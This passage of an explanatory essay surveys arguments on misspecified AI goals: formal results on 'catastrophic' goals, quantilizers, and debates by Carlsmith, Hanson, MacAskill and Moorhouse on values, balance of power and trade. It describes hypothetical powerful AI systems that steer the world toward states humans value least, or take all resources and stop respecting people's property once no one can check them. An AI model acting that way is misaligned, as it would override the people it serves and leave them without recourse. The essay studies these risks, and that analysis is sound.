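Cross and colleagues call a goal *catastrophic* if every optimizer that pursues it, from any starting point, drives the expected value to people down to the lowest possible level as its power grows. They prove that if the number of states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, a goal with just one wrong score can be catastrophic. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, so the researchers would have to rule out even one wrong score in a million.

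The condition is less strict if people consider some states perfect. Suppose there are 1,000 states, of which 99 are perfect, and people give the states at least three different values. A catastrophic goal has to get all 99 wrong and also rate a terrible state too highly, so the researchers can exclude it by keeping the error rate below 10 percent. Even then, an agent that rates one terrible state equal to the perfect ones might choose it. The definition doesn't count that agent's goal as catastrophic, because another optimizer with the same goal might not choose the terrible state.

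If states vary continuously, as the positions of atoms do, no such test is strict enough. The researchers can require the agent's values to be within a tiny margin of human values in all but a tiny fraction of cases. A goal will still pass if it agrees with human values almost everywhere but places its highest value on a narrow range of states around the worst possible one. With enough power, an agent with that goal will steer the world into that range.

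We lose little from an error in the agent's scores if the error is small for *every* state. Suppose the agent's score for a state is never more than 0.05 away from ours. The agent can underrate our best outcome by 0.05 and overrate its own choice by 0.05, so we lose at most 0.1, however powerful it becomes. *On the fragility of values* similarly argues that adding a slightly wrong term to the right utility function does little harm, as long as the term can never make a large difference. It concludes that human values are fragile while we are trying to define them, but fairly robust afterwards. But testing a sample of states can't show that there are no large errors elsewhere.

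In their last model, Cross and colleagues assume that the agent cares about everything people care about and wants more of each thing. It can only be wrong about how much of one to give up for another. Suppose a restaurant's owners value customer satisfaction twice as much as the number of meals served, and their agent does the reverse. If each extra unit of satisfaction means one fewer unit of meals, the agent will give up all satisfaction to serve as many meals as it can, and the owners will get half the value they could have had. If the possible combinations of meals and satisfaction lie along a quarter circle instead of a straight line, the agent will choose a mixture and the owners will get 80 percent.

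Agents like this always end up at a Pareto-optimal outcome, so the worst they can do is the worst such outcome. Some agents that care about satisfaction will still sacrifice it completely for more meals. But none of them would burn down the restaurant, since that would reduce both meals and satisfaction. A complete catastrophe requires a state that is neither better on all counts nor worse on all counts than any other state. Cross and colleagues consider such a state possible but not very natural.

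The results show only that bad goals can pass the tests. Cross and colleagues say their spiked goal isn't a natural one, and that estimating the probability of catastrophe would require knowing which goals training tends to produce. They suggest that training may favour simple goals, but a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

### Are other people any safer?

In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply this reasoning to people, since nothing in it is limited to machines. If optimizing hard for slightly wrong values destroys nearly everything worth having, and people's values differ slightly even after long reflection, then almost anyone else's ideal future might be nearly worthless to you.

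Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless bliss, or with good experiences that aren't real, two of the futures Yudkowsky considers empty. Among utilitarians, classical ones want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative ones care only about reducing suffering. They can agree about building a hospital, but if they had complete control, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it to contain nobody.

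Perhaps you shouldn't trust your future self either, because your values may change if you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better with the universe than fill it with paperclips. But he also thinks that those who expect everyone to agree after enough reflection are making a convenient assumption that nobody has properly defended.

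His readers suggested other ways out. One was that people often want others to get what those others want. If Alice's goals include Bob's getting what he wants, giving her more power need not leave him worse off, even if she would never choose the same things for herself. Another reader imagined a world in which everyone wants plenty of food and doesn't care whether others starve. The people in that world could still all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone.

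A third reader compared adding AI systems to ordinary population growth. Each new person has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. If that were enough to make the world worse for us, we should selfishly prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion. But more people also produce more inventions and trade, so most of us are probably better off. The reader thought the same could be true of AI systems, as long as they weren't warlike or united against humans.

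Others replied that population growth works well because most people care about one another at least a little, and rarely steal or kill even when they could get away with it. Doubling the population by adding only psychopaths would not work as well. Another reply was that a smaller population might eventually become just as wealthy, with more for each person.

The comparison with newborn children shows that agents with different values aren't bad for us just because they exist. But we can learn little from it about what happens when one agent can take everything, because no newborn has ever been able to do that.

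### Would our descendants share our values?

Robin Hanson complains that people hold AI to a standard that no future could meet. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures can vary enormously and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, a pace that will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, even without AI, and that they may arrive while we are still alive and be more powerful than us.

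Hanson accepts that a single AI that suddenly improved itself and conquered the world would be less likely to respect the property of older humans than a whole society that changed together. But he considers such a sudden change implausible, and asks why it should matter so much whether our successors come from mathematics and metal or from sex and parenting. One commenter answered that the AI scenario also includes the death of all humans.

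He worries that people who see the future too clearly will vote to stop it. He thinks they would have rejected most past changes too if they had foreseen them, as they did with nuclear energy. In his essay *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he says this fear could lead to central powers strong enough to control change worldwide and allow only what most people approve of.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AI systems having jobs in a human economy to their having humanlike values. He also doubts that laws will protect people if AI systems hold most of the power needed to enforce them. He takes Hanson's point about human descendants more seriously. If Hanson is right that their values will come to horrify us, even after we have thought carefully about them, that looks like a reason to control the future *more*.

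Hanson's supporters might ask whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is the wrong test, because nearly anyone would be glad to have their own values. If we created people who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad we hadn't made them more like us. We should ask instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't shape our values. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then forcing later generations to keep it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

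Whether that kind of agreement is likely depends partly on how deep the changes go. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz presents a dispute about this between Katja and Robin. Katja suggests that core values such as happiness have changed little, while the things people value as means to them have changed a lot. Robin answers that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. If he is right, even our most basic values may not last unless somebody protects them.

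### One optimizer with the right goal

The most ambitious response is to build the winner ourselves and give it the right goal. If this worked, no rival could start a war or ruin the result with threats. The winner could also try to be fair to everyone. Yudkowsky's version, *coherent extrapolated volition*, would have an AI do what humans would want if they knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that they would agree. He wanted it to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, partly because he thought they shouldn't "be jerks" or appoint themselves to decide everyone's destiny. Carlsmith thinks the same reasons might apply to AI systems that already share the world with us and whose interests matter morally.

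But people might not agree enough for this to work. *Convergence and Compromise* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) argues that today's moral agreement is a poor guide to how much we will agree later. Most people want health and wealth because these help with almost anything else. Once we have plenty of both, we will have to decide what they are for. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares about satisfying preferences may then want completely different lives for us.

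MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Their views could diverge much further as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same place are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. If there are no objective moral facts, nothing obvious would bring their views back together. If such facts do exist, they might seem so strange that people wouldn't want to act on them, even after superintelligent advisers had explained them.

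An optimizer that takes instructions from everyone may find little agreement about what to do with most of the universe. It could still give each group a share, but then its makers have to choose how to divide the universe as well as what goal to give the optimizer. If they make a serious mistake in either choice, nobody else will be strong enough to correct it.

### A balance of several

Another response is to make sure that no single optimizer prevails. People already live with others whose ideal futures they would hate, without agreeing on a utility function, because property, elections, courts and the threat of resistance usually stop anyone from gaining absolute power. A balance of power also gives people time to notice mistakes.

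Carlsmith imagines a group of people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They are kind, obey the law and keep their paperclips in their garages. A liberal society has no more reason to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. Suppose they gradually come to own most of the galaxies through hard work and honest trade, while everyone else keeps a home and far more resources than people have today. Carlsmith thinks this would be a terrible waste, but very different from a paperclip maker killing everyone, because the other people would have lost a competition for unclaimed galaxies and might still live very well.

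There is good reason to care about how an optimizer prevails as well as what it wants, because an agent that respects other people's lives and property could leave them with a great deal, even if its own goals were worthless to them. But the agent would have to keep respecting their property once nobody could force it to.

A balance of power helps people only if they or someone who cares about them has enough power to defend their share. They wouldn't need to hold most of the power. But if the only powers are AI systems that want paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, those systems may keep one another in check forever while humans get nothing. They might even merge and act as one.

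### Optimizing less hard

If the trouble comes from pursuing a slightly wrong goal too far, an agent could stop earlier. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as *quantilizers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of its possible actions instead of always choosing the best.

Suppose the agent at the railway junction picks at random from the half of the chance outcomes that it ranks highest. The crash, which it ranks first, had a 1 percent chance and now has a 2 percent chance. The expected value to people still rises from 0.66 to 0.82, even though the agent's goal is still wrong. The chance of a crash rises to 10 percent if the agent picks from the top tenth, and a crash is certain if it picks from the top hundredth.

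Choosing from the top tenth can't make any disaster more than ten times as likely as it was at the baseline. This limit holds even if nobody knows which disaster the agent favours, so it is the most direct answer to a narrow spike in the agent's values. But the baseline must be reasonably safe, and the risk returns each time the agent acts.

The quantilizer also falls short of the 0.9 that a perfect agent with the right goal would reach at the junction. A rival that optimizes harder may get to the resources first, so an agent that holds back is safest if others also hold back or are too weak to take advantage. Limits therefore seem most useful while people are unsure of an agent's goal and can still change it.

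### Trade between value systems

Forethought is more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and let the minority have all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, even if the minority started with very little power, because the minority values the distant galaxies so much more than anyone else does.

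Groups can also share the same resources. If some people value only bliss and others mainly wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that with this kind of trade, the future could still be mostly great even if only a minority held the right view, perhaps as few as one person in a million, provided they wanted to act on it and could bargain with the rest.

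Groups have less to gain from deals with each other when they always want more resources and each has its own very particular use for them. Groups with similar values can be the worst partners. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but follow different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy them both. Either of them may find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment.

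Trade also depends on institutions that let the groups make binding contracts and keep the majority from banning what the minority values. Timing matters too, because someone who is poor today may settle for a comfortable life but might want galaxies once they are rich enough to have bought everything else they want.

Threats are a more serious problem. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether he gives in or not. Suppose groups use 98 percent of all resources to make good things and 2 percent to carry out threats. If each unit used for threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit used well does good, the total is 98 − 100 = −2, which is worse than nothing. People with good values might also lose most of their resources to extortion because they are less willing to make threats. MacAskill and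 Moorhouse therefore think it would be worth giving up a lot to prevent threats, though they admit they haven't studied the problem in depth.

MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future was less than 1 percent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent. He still expects most of the possible value to be lost, which might seem to be a reason for each of us to seek as much power as we can.

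Forethought argues that power-seeking achieves little even where the case for it is strongest. Suppose nobody else will ever share your values, and you have a billionth of the world's power. Increasing that share a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by about a millionth of what you could achieve with total control. Now suppose instead that people, aliens and AI systems would often come to agree, and that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving to reach a future a tenth as valuable as the best possible one. Raising its chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then be worth just as much, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think many people could do better than that.

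If everyone sought power and one succeeded, trade would be much less likely to help. The winner might have the wrong values, and the others would have little left to offer in exchange for a better future.
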